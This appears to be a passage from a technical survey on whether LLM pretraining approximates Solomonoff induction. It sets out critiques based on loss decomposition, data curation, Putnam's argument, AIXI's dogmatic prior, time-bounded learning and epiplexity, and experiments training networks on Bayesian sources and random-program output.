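The split of log-loss into entropy and KL divergence supports a sceptical reading of pretraining as well as the Bayesian one. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) starts from this split and concludes that next-token training does not by itself produce a Solomonoff predictor, and that any resemblance to one must come from the data, the architecture or components added around the model.

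### What the loss leaves open

Training can reduce only the KL term, so the log-loss is lowest when the network matches the distribution P of its training data. Solomonoff's formula weights every program by its length, but the log-loss doesn't involve programs or their lengths. It depends only on the probabilities the network gives to tokens, so two networks with the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one searches through programs and the other looks up the probabilities in a table. A language model is therefore not a Solomonoff predictor "by virtue of that objective alone".

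The binary digits of π illustrate the difference between statistical and algorithmic regularity. A compressor that exploits repeated strings or uneven frequencies needs about one bit per digit, as it would for coin flips, yet a short program can print any number of the digits. Zenil and colleagues therefore treat good compression as weak evidence of algorithmic induction. LZW, a common compressor that builds a dictionary of repeated strings, shortens any repetitive file without searching for a program that generates it, and a network that compresses better may only have captured more redundancy of the same kind. They would prefer a test on sequences that ordinary compressors shrink equally well but that come from programs of different lengths.

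In their argument about computing power, the data, the model class and the loss are fixed. Extra computation can then only bring the trained network's loss closer to the lowest loss possible in that class. Suppose that every training sequence comes from flipping a coin of random bias, so that the best predictor is Laplace's formula. After the sequence 01010101, which has four 0s in eight symbols, the formula gives another 0 a probability of 5/10. An undertrained network might give 0.47, and one trained for much longer might give 0.4999. Neither network will predict that the alternation continues, because sequences in this data alternate only by chance.

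In a search over programs, by contrast, raising the limits on program length and running time adds hypotheses that were previously out of reach, even if the observations stay the same. Zenil and colleagues favour the Coding Theorem Method, which runs large numbers of small programs and counts how often each output appears. This takes a lot of computation, since each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs.

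The claim about computation is correct, but developers rarely increase computation alone. They usually enlarge the network and the data set too, which changes both the model class and the target. Zenil and colleagues count a larger network as "an architectural expansion" and reply that the loss still does not rank the models in the larger class by program length. That reply leaves open whether something else in training does so. If the training data is already a rich mixture of sources, reaching the same optimum more accurately is the progress that supporters of the Bayesian view expect from scale.

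### Who chooses the data

Developers do not train on raw web text. They filter out spam, repeat good sources and add synthetic examples. Zenil and colleagues represent such choices with a weight w(x) for each example x, which turns the original distribution P into

$$P_w(x) \;=\; \frac{w(x)\,P(x)}{Z_w}$$

where Z_w rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A document that a filter removes has w = 0, and one that developers show three times as often has w = 3. The loss identity applies again with P_w in place of P, so the optimum is now P_w. Whatever weights the developers choose, training rewards the network for matching the result, and the loss does not determine which weights they should have chosen. If a model becomes better at mathematics because its developers selected more mathematical text, then on this argument part of the inductive work was theirs, and we should count their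 selection as part of the learning system.

The paper measures the size of such an intervention by the KL divergence of P_w from P. Discarding half of all documents gives a divergence of exactly one bit per document, whether the discarded half was spam or included all the mathematics. Zenil and colleagues therefore present the divergence as a measure only of how far the intervention shifts the distribution, not of quality or human effort.

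For an ideal network, changing the proportions of the training data has very little effect. Suppose that 1% of documents are computer code and developers give code ten times its original weight, which raises its share to about 9.2%. On a code document, the upper bound on the network's regret, relative to a predictor given the information from the start that the document is code, falls from 6.6 bits to 3.4. That saves about three bits, once, on a document that may take thousands of bits to encode. Removing code altogether eliminates the guarantee, and no reweighting can bring back a source that P lacks. Coverage therefore matters far more than proportions for an ideal learner. Similarly, Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem about random programs allows almost any weighting that leaves every finite program some probability.

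Real networks have limited capacity and train on a limited number of examples, so a source that makes up 1% of the data may get too little training for the network to learn it well. The curation argument is therefore stronger against actual models than against the ideal one. It also applies whenever someone builds the data to have a particular structure. Zenil and colleagues give the example of networks trained on the output of a universal machine, where the optimisation was ordinary and the program generator supplied the algorithmic structure.

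### Symbolic model synthesis

Zenil and colleagues argue that next-token training lacks *symbolic model synthesis*, which means building, manipulating and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. Their simplest example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A table of the observed numbers and their frequencies implies nothing about what comes next, while the program "generate successive even numbers" implies 10 and then 12. The program may be wrong, since infinitely many others fit the same four numbers, but the next observation can refute it. A system that performs model synthesis proposes candidate models, works out what each one implies, tests those implications against something independent and keeps the models that pass.

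The independent test matters because the paper is also about whether AI systems can improve themselves without limit. If a model trains its successor only on its own output, the model's distribution replaces P, and the optimal successor is an exact copy of the model. Improvement requires a criterion from outside that distribution, such as the rules of chess, a proof checker or the measured running time of a program. The data can still be entirely synthetic. For example, a chess program can generate every game it learns from, because the rules determine who won.

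A related argument is that two mechanisms can produce the same observations but behave differently when someone intervenes, so matching the observations is not enough to identify the mechanism. This is true, but it also applies to the Solomonoff predictor, which keeps every program that fits the output so far and has no evidence for preferring the shorter ones until the programs' outputs diverge. Experiments would help both kinds of predictor distinguish between such mechanisms.

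Zenil and colleagues tested the value of explicit mechanisms by building 11,250 generators of binary sequences, including repeating patterns and simple arithmetic rules, and selecting 48 as targets. Each method received the first 16 bits of a target's sequence and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits alone got 54% of the predictions right, barely above chance, and identified none of the 48 generators. A predictor that averaged all the generators consistent with the 16 bits, with equal weights, got 75% right. Weighting the generators by program length instead lowered accuracy to 65%.

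The comparison gives the search methods a large advantage, because they began with a list of candidates that included the right answer, while the transformer began with random weights and 16 bits. By the logic of the curation argument, drawing up that list is inductive work too. The experiment also doesn't test the Bayesian account of pretraining, which concerns a network already trained on many sequences from many generators. Weighting the candidates equally scored better than weighting them by program length, which is a problem for the view that length weighting is what is missing. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that their results support the value of access to explicit mechanisms more than any particular preference for simplicity.

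A transformer would meet their requirement if it learned to construct executable models, call tools to test them and revise them after failed predictions, so the missing part need not be a separate symbolic module. In their abstract, they describe two recent frontier systems, Fable and Astra, as incorporating model synthesis, which makes them "better, though still limited, candidates" for higher forms of induction. The paper classifies the two systems this way without analysing either. The classification is reasonable under their definition, because a coding agent that writes a program, runs it against tests and rewrites it when the tests fail carries out much of the loop they describe. But it also narrows their criticism to pretraining on its own, so the criticism may not apply to what developers build on top of a pretrained model.

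### One loss, three training sets

Minimising the log-loss can produce a predictor that prefers short programs, even if the loss itself contains no such preference. We can see this by imagining the same ideal network trained with the same loss on each of three collections of binary sequences, and then given 01010101.

If the sequences come from coins of random bias, the network gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, as before.

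Now suppose that the sequences are repeating blocks. For each sequence, the trainer picks a block length k with probability 2^−k, fills the block with k coin flips and repeats it forever. Any particular block of length k then has a probability of 2^−2k, the same as a program 2k bits long. After 01010101, the block 01 still fits, with a weight of 1/16. So do 0101, 010101 and 01010101, which have much smaller weights and also predict a 0. Only blocks of nine bits or more can put a 1 next, and the ones that do have a combined weight of 2^−17. The network with the lowest loss therefore gives the next 0 a probability of 8,739/8,740. The loss is the same as before, but the network now weights hypotheses by their length because the training sequences were generated with those weights.

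This predictor is still narrow. Given the binary digits of π, it always keeps at least half its weight on repeating blocks that have already appeared in full, so it keeps predicting repetition that never lasts. If the third training set consists of the outputs of random programs, the optimal predictor is the Solomonoff predictor, whose total extra log-loss on π is at most about the length of a short program that prints the digits.

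Small-scale experiments show the same dependence in trained networks. Genewein and colleagues review experiments on sequences from coins whose bias changes at unannounced times. Networks trained on one distribution of change points came within about 0.01 nats of the exact Bayesian algorithm over 256 symbols. When the change points followed a different distribution, both the networks and the exact algorithm for the original data did worse than a predictor designed for the new sequences, because both relied on the assumptions of the original data.

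Both camps therefore accept the identity and much of what follows from it. Genewein and colleagues write that a network's hypotheses depend on its training data, its expressivity and how well it was optimised. Zenil and colleagues include the same three factors in their equations, as the reweighted data, the model class and the remaining optimisation error. The two camps disagree partly about what to credit when a network trained on suitable data behaves like a universal predictor. Supporters credit pretraining, while Zenil and colleagues credit whoever or whatever supplied the data, but the network can predict the same things either way.

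The remaining disagreement is about facts. Human text might resemble the output of a universal machine closely enough that a model that fits it well is a nearly universal predictor, or it might resemble the repeating blocks, with many regularities but only of certain kinds. Real networks might also fall well short of the optimum. "Statistical fitting" accurately describes the training objective in all of these cases, including the one in which the result is Solomonoff induction, so we cannot infer from the phrase alone which case we are in.

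The paper's title claims more than its central argument does. Zenil and colleagues concede that a neural network "could in principle learn or implement a Solomonoff-like bounded procedure", and that their result does not prove transformers incapable of it. They argue only that the loss does not guarantee it, and they give the same reply to the claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) that training itself approximates Solomonoff's prior. The word "lossy" also needs qualifying, because although the weights alone do not preserve the whole training text, the same network combined with an arithmetic coder compresses text without loss. The title's assertion that existing models are not Solomonoff estimators requires evidence about the models themselves, for which Zenil and colleagues rely on measurements of 26 of them.

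## The case that universal induction is the wrong ideal

Zenil and colleagues disagree with supporters of the Bayesian account about whether pretraining leads towards the Solomonoff predictor, but both sides treat it as the standard. Other critics reject that standard. Some argue that no predictor is universal in a sense that could explain real predictors or guide their design. Others object that a theory of learning that ignores running time leaves out most of what makes learning useful.

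### No usable predictor is universal

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) starts from the idea that a universal predictor should eventually learn every computable pattern and should itself be computable, so that someone could use it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no method can meet both conditions.

The proof works for any computable predictor of 0s and 1s. A program can run the predictor on the sequence so far, append a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor's log-loss is at least one bit on every symbol, no better than random guessing. Similarly, if a program keeps extending a text with the token to which a language model gives the lowest probability, and the model has a vocabulary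 of 100,000 tokens, the model's loss is at least 16.6 bits per token.

Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it is not computable. A user can approximate it, but the approximation keeps changing, so at each step the user has to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if the user decides by a computable rule, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies again. Without a computable rule, the user cannot carry out the method. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method, and that it is misleading to describe Solomonoff's as coming close.

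Putnam's argument has limited practical force, because the sequence that defeats a predictor has to be built from the predictor itself. Suppose a network's code and weights take up a trillion bits. A program for the defeating sequence is then about a trillion bits long, and the Solomonoff predictor's own loss on the sequence could be that large. The argument therefore guarantees that the network falls behind only after about a trillion symbols of that sequence. A network might still match the Solomonoff predictor on all the data it is likely to be given. Whether it does depends on what those data are, which is close to Sterkenburg's own conclusion. Every usable method has an *inductive bias*, a set of assumptions that suit some data and not others, and he thinks researchers should study the biases of neural networks directly.

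He is also sceptical that Solomonoff's formula justifies Occam's razor. The formula gives shorter programs more weight if the bits of a random program come from a fair coin. But suppose they come from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of 0.35, and a program of two 0s has a probability of 0.01, so length no longer determines weight. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that varying the universal machine yields the same family of predictors with either coin. These predictors are reliable because they give every computable source some weight. A defender can answer that the weights still determine how large the regret may be, so a preference for short programs leads to good predictions quickly when the true source is simple. But whether real sources are simple in the chosen language is an empirical question, which the theorem doesn't address.

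### Neth's dilemma

Each universal machine defines a different Solomonoff predictor. The invariance theorem limits how far the predictors of any two given machines can disagree, but Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, one can choose two machines whose predictors assign it probabilities in any ratio.

Defenders usually reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the limit, since the predictors for all machines converge to the true probabilities on data from a computable source. They answer the objection that none of these predictors is computable by saying that we can use approximations. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the two replies are incompatible. No computable approximation behaves in the limit as the ideal does, so anyone who relies on approximations loses the convergence that made the choice of machine seem harmless.

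Suppose two engineers each approximate the Solomonoff predictor by running every program of up to 30 bits, but on different machines. A program that prints 01 forever takes 20 bits on the first machine and 50 on the second. Given the sequence 010101…, the first engineer's predictor soon becomes almost certain of each next symbol. The second engineer's predictor excludes the program because it is too long, and may never learn the pattern, however much data arrives. The two ideal predictors would have agreed after a modest number of errors.

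If the engineers raise the limit by a computable rule as more data comes in, the whole procedure is still a single computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. The same is true of a schedule for training ever larger networks, if a program could carry out the schedule. Approximations do converge to the ideal for any fixed sequence as the computation grows without end, but there is no such guarantee when the data and the computation grow together, as they do in practice.

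Sterkenburg takes the point about approximation further, arguing that for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which it counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff predictor. One designs the machine so that it can run only that predictor within the chosen limits. Even a predictor that always answers 50% would qualify. Saying that pretraining approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore empty until someone specifies the machine.

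Approximating universal induction is a specific goal if the universal machine is fixed in advance. When researchers train a network on the output of a particular universal machine, they can compare the network with a predictor for that machine. Nobody has specified a machine for internet text. Sterkenburg thinks that without one, the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether the math was needed to reach that advice.

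### A prior that traps AIXI

A bad choice of universal Turing machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no comparable guarantee holds for the agent AIXI. A predictor can correct its mistakes because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its mistakes may go uncorrected.

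Their main example works for any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They start with AIXI's usual mixture of environments and add one more. The added environment behaves exactly like the usual mixture as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. They give the added environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

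While the agent does nothing, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can change the balance between them. After rescaling, the added environment keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. If the highest possible value is 1, the expected value of any other action is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon$$

AIXI will do nothing as long as doing nothing has an expected value above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call the prior that produces this behavior the *dogmatic prior*, because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary rule to avoid expected punishment.

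The machine behind this prior is not very strange by the usual measure, which is the length of the interpreter needed to run the ordinary machine on it. With ε at 0.01, seven bits are enough. A predictor that used the dogmatic machine would have a one-time loss of only about seven bits, but an agent can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. In a task that rewards each correctly guessed bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

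The Legg–Hutter score also depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXI gets the highest score only if the agent and the score use the same machine. If the score uses a different one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

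Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, and they describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural one. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine doesn't help either, because someone then has to choose the reference machine.

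Adding exploration is a more practical remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss the agent BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is chosen. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where rewards are low and the best remaining policy is easy to find.

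### Letting the data choose the machine

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an amortised predictor on it. The make-up of the training data then serves as the prior, so a source that is common in the data gets a short code even if its shortest program on a textbook machine is long. The data thus take the place of a reference machine, and nobody has to defend one on philosophical grounds. Real-world data also give a learner no obvious reason to expect endless punishment for leaving some arbitrary policy, so a model trained on them seems unlikely to end up with the dogmatic prior.

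This reply gives up much of what made the ideal attractive. Someone still has to decide which sources are interesting, just as someone had to choose Leike and Hutter's reference machine. And if a model predicts well because its training data resemble the world, its success comes from an ordinary inductive bias of the kind Sterkenburg describes, and calling the result universal adds little to the explanation.

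Recorded data also contain little about the consequences of actions that nobody took, and those are the cases in which a bad prior harms an agent. More data of the same kind would not correct the prior.

### Past data as a way to save time

However its machine is chosen, the Solomonoff predictor doesn't account for running time. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) build a theory in which time is central. They consider tasks that come with a checker, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests or a proof that a proof-checking program must accept. In principle, a solver can do these tasks without any knowledge by trying possible answers one by one until the checker accepts one.

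Leonid Levin and Solomonoff showed how to do better than blind enumeration with a universal solver, which searches through programs and spends more time on the shorter ones. Whenever a specialised program A of length ℓ(A) solves a problem in time T_A, the universal solver solves it in at most about 2^ℓ(A) × T_A. The factor 2^ℓ(A) is about 10^30 for a program of only 100 bits, and Achille and Soatto argue that the purpose of learning is to reduce it.

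Let h be a sequence of steps that reaches a solution, such as a model's written reasoning. The sequence has T(h) steps, and the model gives it a probability of ν(h). Its code length is ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h). A systematic search that follows the model's probabilities finds it in roughly

$$\tau(h) \;=\; \frac{T(h)}{\nu(h)} \;=\; 2^{\ell(h)}\,T(h)$$

steps. Achille and Soatto call τ the *proper time*. It treats lucky guessing and exhaustive search alike. If a solver guesses the first ten bits of a password and tries every possibility for the rest, its successful runs are 1,024 times shorter but also 1,024 times rarer, so τ stays the same.

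Training on a data set D changes the code length from ℓ(h) to ℓ(h | D). Dividing the old search time by the new one gives the speed-up:

$$\frac{\tau(h)}{\tau(h\mid D)} \;=\; 2^{\,\ell(h)-\ell(h\mid D)}$$

The exponent is how many bits shorter the solution's description becomes given the data, which Achille and Soatto treat as the information shared by the data and the solution. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a code length of 40 bits. At a billion steps per second, the search takes about 13 days. If the model has learned a lemma from past proofs that cuts the code length to 15 bits, the search takes about a thirtieth of a second. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the result is simple algebra once one accepts their definition of time, so its value depends on that definition.

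Achille and Soatto also derive a limit on how much learning from old tasks can speed up solving new ones, and it runs against the usual preference for simplicity. If old and new tasks come independently from the same process q, the old ones can only provide information about q. The logarithm of the speed-up is therefore at most about K(q), the complexity of the process. Solomonoff's prior takes only a few lines to define, so its K(q) is tiny. Solutions drawn from it share almost nothing, and studying a million of them would barely help a universal solver with the next one. Learning helps most in a complicated world where the same facts and methods keep coming up. They illustrate this with an endless store of random facts, a few of which come up constantly and most only rarely. The information that past text shares with future text then grows as a power of the amount of text.

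Under this theory, unlimited computation can make learning unnecessary. A model with no penalty for time can use brute force to solve any task whose solutions can be checked. Achille and Soatto compare such a model to a savant, and they want to measure intelligence by success per unit of time instead. They consider Solomonoff induction "hardly 'intelligence' in any reasonable sense of the term" because it repeats the same enormous search every time it is given the same problem.

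Their results apply only where a checker exists. They concede that most real problems also involve uncertainty about what counts as a good answer. Ordinary prediction has no checker to consult before the next symbol arrives. The theory also supports pretraining more than its criticism of Solomonoff suggests. A model that compresses solutions by ten more bits finds them about 1,000 times faster, so developers should still want lower log-loss on solutions. The disagreement is about why lower log-loss is valuable. Because the limit uses Kolmogorov complexity, it also depends on a choice of machine.

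### What a bounded observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a learner with limited computation can take from a data set. They consider every program P that computes probabilities for the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the shortest two-part code:

$$P^* \;=\; \arg\min_{P}\;\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\,\big\}$$

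The length of the chosen program, |P\*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The expected log-loss under P\* is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount of information that still looks random to the observer. Both depend on the time limit.

A pseudorandom generator shows why the limit matters. Suppose a short program expands a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. The Solomonoff predictor, which in effect tests all 2^256 possible seeds, has a total loss of at most about that many bits, so it soon predicts the rest of the output almost perfectly.

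No efficient learner can do this if the generator is cryptographically secure. It can do no better than treat the output as coin flips, which takes a tiny program and about a million bits of log-loss. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for polynomial-time observers, the output has nearly maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Data can therefore have very low Kolmogorov complexity and still contain almost nothing that a real network could learn.

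Other simple programs produce data that a bounded observer can learn a great deal from. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and its two neighbours' values. The models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they soon predicted perfectly, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the measured epiplexity was much higher than under the other two rules.

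The programs for the three rules are almost identical, and an observer with enough time could run any of them directly. A model that can't carry out all 48 steps has to find shortcuts. With rule 54, these probably involve recognising small patterns that travel along the row and learning what happens when they collide. That knowledge takes a longer program than the rule does. When Finzi and colleagues let models work through the intermediate rows, those models did worse with little computation, but past a certain amount of computation they suddenly did better. The epiplexity also dropped sharply, probably because the models had found the short program that applies the rule.

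This complicates the argument that next-token training only matches a distribution, because matching it may require skills that the program behind the data never used. In another experiment, the data came from random tables giving the probability of each next symbol, and the model saw only part of each table. The generating program only had to read the table, but the model also had to learn to estimate the missing entries from the symbols so far. Measured epiplexity was highest when the model had to both read the visible entries and estimate the missing ones.

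The area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues used a more careful method and found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, and the least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random. They also trained models on the same chess games written in two orders. Putting the final board before the moves raised both the loss and the epiplexity, and the resulting model was better at judging which side was ahead. They warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer to a particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it. The definition also assumes a fixed universal machine without settling which one to use.

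### Putting time into the prior

Defenders of the ideal can reply that it is easy to include time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior* in 2002, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. A closely related version, which Achille and Soatto discuss, divides each program's weight by its running time:

$$w(p) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{T(p)}$$

Dividing a program's weight by its running time penalizes a program that runs for 1,024 steps as much as ten extra bits of length would. Very slow programs then have so little weight that one can stop running them and still bound the error, which makes the prior computable. The division also keeps the expected running time of a search finite. If someone picks programs by length alone and runs each to completion, the expected running time is infinite, even excluding programs that never halt, because a few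 of the rest are extraordinarily slow.

A computable prior can still be impractical to compute. Achille and Soatto cite a result that the time needed to approximate this prior grows doubly exponentially with the precision required, and Genewein and colleagues describe versions of AIXI with a speed prior as impractical. Putnam's argument also applies again once the prior is computable, so every predictor based on it fails on some computable sequence. The prior still depends on the choice of machine, which now affects running times as well as program lengths.

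The pseudorandom generator shows that a speed prior also has a gap: it accounts for the computation needed to run a program but not the computation needed to find it, which is where a real learner spends most of its effort. With the right seed, the generator is both short and fast, so a speed prior gives it nearly as much weight as Solomonoff's prior does. A predictor based on the speed prior would therefore still work out the sequence after a few thousand bits at most.

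Achille and Soatto conclude that the only way to avoid the search is to train a system that estimates how likely a solution is to work and how long it will take. The log-loss has no term for running time, so if a pretrained model tends towards fast solutions, that tendency must come from its data, the way training searches, or an architecture that limits the computation per token.

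## Can networks learn a universal predictor from data?

By the amortised-prediction theorem, a perfectly trained network matches the Bayesian mixture over its training sources. Such a network would be nearly universal if its training data were rich enough. Real networks are not perfectly trained, so researchers first compared them with the exact Bayesian answer on sources simple enough to compute it. They then moved to harder sources, and eventually to the output of random programs.

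### Matching exact Bayesian predictors

The earliest of these comparisons used sources such as coins with random biases. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained small LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. On ten prediction tasks with 20-symbol sequences, their predictions were "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact ones. Training runs that started from different random weights all converged on the same behaviour.

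Mikulik and colleagues also examined the networks' memory states. Predicting a coin optimally requires remembering only the numbers of heads and tails. They trained a second network to translate these counts into LSTM memory states and had the LSTM predict from the translated states. Its predictions stayed close to the correct ones, and translating memory states into counts worked too. The memory states of untrained networks were often about as easy to translate, so the agreement in predictions is stronger evidence than the success of the translation.

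A coin whose bias changes at unannounced times is much harder to predict, because the predictor has to work out both when the changes happened and what the current bias is. In one version studied in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), the bias changes at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2, and the same rule then applies to each half, each quarter and so on. Under this rule, a 256-symbol sequence can be divided in about 2 × 10^45 ways. An algorithm called Partition Tree Weighting averages over all of them efficiently by reusing its results for shared segments. An LSTM trained only on the sequences matched the algorithm's performance to within about 0.01 nats in total on 10,000 new sequences. Genewein and colleagues also prove that a predictor without memory can't do this in general, however large it is.

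In a *variable-order Markov source*, the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. For example, a source might use one bias whenever the last symbol was 0, but use one of two other biases after a 1, depending on the symbol before it. To generate a random source, start with a single bias, split it in two with probability 1/2 according to the preceding symbol, and repeat this for each branch. The exact Bayesian predictor is Context Tree Weighting, an algorithm that averages over every tree up to a maximum depth. Grau-Moya and colleagues allowed trees up to 24 symbols deep and tested networks on 6,000 sequences. Larger networks had less regret, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched the exact algorithm.

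That result is less impressive than the maximum depth suggests. Half of the trees drawn this way never split, so about half of the test sequences were plain coin flips. Contexts of 11 or more symbols were rare, and the networks performed worst on medium-length contexts.

A more demanding comparison uses sources in which behavior in one context gives information about others. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses sequences drawn from 16 labels, each standing for a pair of hidden values, one with two options and one with eight. The two values evolve independently. The assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network must infer from the sequence itself which labels are related. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's regret is 0.038 bits per symbol, compared with 0.124 for a predictor that treats the labels as unrelated.

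Transformers with two layers had a regret of 0.134 to 0.143 bits, no better than ignoring the hidden structure. Transformers with eight layers and more training reached 0.040 bits and learned almost all of that structure. Feder and Urbanke changed network size and the amount of training together, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. They also caution that a network can match the exact predictor's loss without computing posterior probabilities.

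All these sources belong to narrow families that researchers chose because the exact answer is feasible to compute. The results show that ordinary training can find a complicated Bayesian predictor, at least in networks of up to 26 million weights, but they don't show that it can find a universal one.

### Training on the output of random programs

No program can compute the Solomonoff predictor M, but a universal machine given random coin flips as input produces samples from it. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on such samples.

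Because a random program may never finish, they limit programs to L bits, stop the machine after s steps, and cut the output off at n symbols. The samples then follow

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) \;=\; \sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\; U^s(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

for sequences x of up to n symbols, where U^s is the machine stopped after s steps. This is the earlier approximation of M from below with an added limit on output length, so it converges to M as the three limits grow. A network trained on ever more samples approaches M too, under the usual assumptions of realisability and convergence.

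Many programs stop printing early, but networks usually train on sequences of equal length. Grau-Moya and colleagues pad the short outputs with arbitrary symbols and exclude those symbols from the loss. The network then learns the probability of the next symbol given that there is one. This is a normalised version of M with the same convergence guarantee.

### Choosing better programs without losing universality

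Most random programs print something trivial, such as the same symbol over and over. It would be more efficient to draw programs from another distribution Q that favours interesting ones. The resulting *generalised Solomonoff prior* replaces the weight 2^−ℓ(q) with Q(q):

$$M_U^Q(x) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*} Q(q)$$

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this prior is still universal under three conditions. First, Q must be a computable probability distribution over endless strings of program bits. Second, every finite string must have a positive probability of being the start of the program. Third, the probability of the first n bits of any endless program must shrink to zero as n grows.

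The proof uses arithmetic coding, which can convert fair coin flips into a sample from Q. A new machine V performs this conversion on its input and then runs the result on U. Feeding fair coin flips to V therefore gives the same distribution of outputs as feeding programs sampled from Q to U. This makes the generalised prior for U the ordinary Solomonoff prior for V, and the rest of the proof shows that V can be made universal.

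It is easy to accidentally break the condition that Q be a proper probability distribution. For example, changing each program's weight from 2^−ℓ to 4^−ℓ, a seemingly slight increase in the preference for short programs, breaks it. On a sequence of fair coin flips, the resulting predictor infinitely often assigns a probability below 1/3 to the symbol that occurs, when that probability should converge to 1/2.

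Favouring some programs is thus equivalent to choosing a different universal machine, and it has the same drawback. Suppose a programming language has seven instructions, and Q gives one of them a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/7. A program that contains this instruction 50 times then has a code about 360 bits longer, and the regret bound for its output rises by the same amount. The predictor remains universal, but it may need much more data to predict that program's output well.

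### What the networks learned

For the experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues built BrainPhoque, a machine based on a minimal programming language. Its seven instructions move a pointer left or right along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, open or close a loop, and print the number. The machine generates each program while running it and skips any instruction to close a loop that was never opened, so every program is valid. Programs ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

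The experiments used five kinds of network, each in three sizes: transformers, LSTMs, simpler recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with either a stack or a tape as extra memory. The largest transformer had six layers and the largest LSTM had three. Each network was trained for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, for a total of 64 million sequences per network.

Larger networks had lower regret, and regret rose with the length of the program behind the sequence, as the theory predicts. Nobody could calculate how close the networks came to M, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared their losses with an upper bound on M's loss. To get this bound, they removed redundant instructions from the program that had generated each sequence and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, even though they never saw the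 programs. But the bound is loose, because many other programs print the same sequence and M adds up the weights of all of them, so a network could have a lower loss than the bound without coming near M.

They also tested whether the skills transferred to other tasks. Some of these were algorithmic: 15 tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting, that require different kinds of memory. Transformers trained only on BrainPhoque output transferred best to these, although the rise in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to variable-order Markov sources. The baseline was a predictor that guesses uniformly at random, which is easy to beat, so these results show that the networks learned something useful for other tasks, but not that they had become general.

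The training data may partly explain the modest results. Only about one in 5,000 random programs produced an interesting sequence, meaning one without an obvious regular pattern. At that rate, 64 million sequences would include only about 13,000 interesting ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues filtered out the boring sequences and fitted a simple model to the remaining programs, predicting each instruction from the previous two. Programs drawn from this model print more often and rarely contain pairs of instructions that cancel out. The share of interesting programs rose from 0.02% to 2.5%, which the paper reports as a 137-fold improvement. By the theorem on Q, the new sampler remains universal as long as no instruction ever has a probability of zero. However, the published networks had not been retrained on its output, so the results don't show whether the better data improves prediction.

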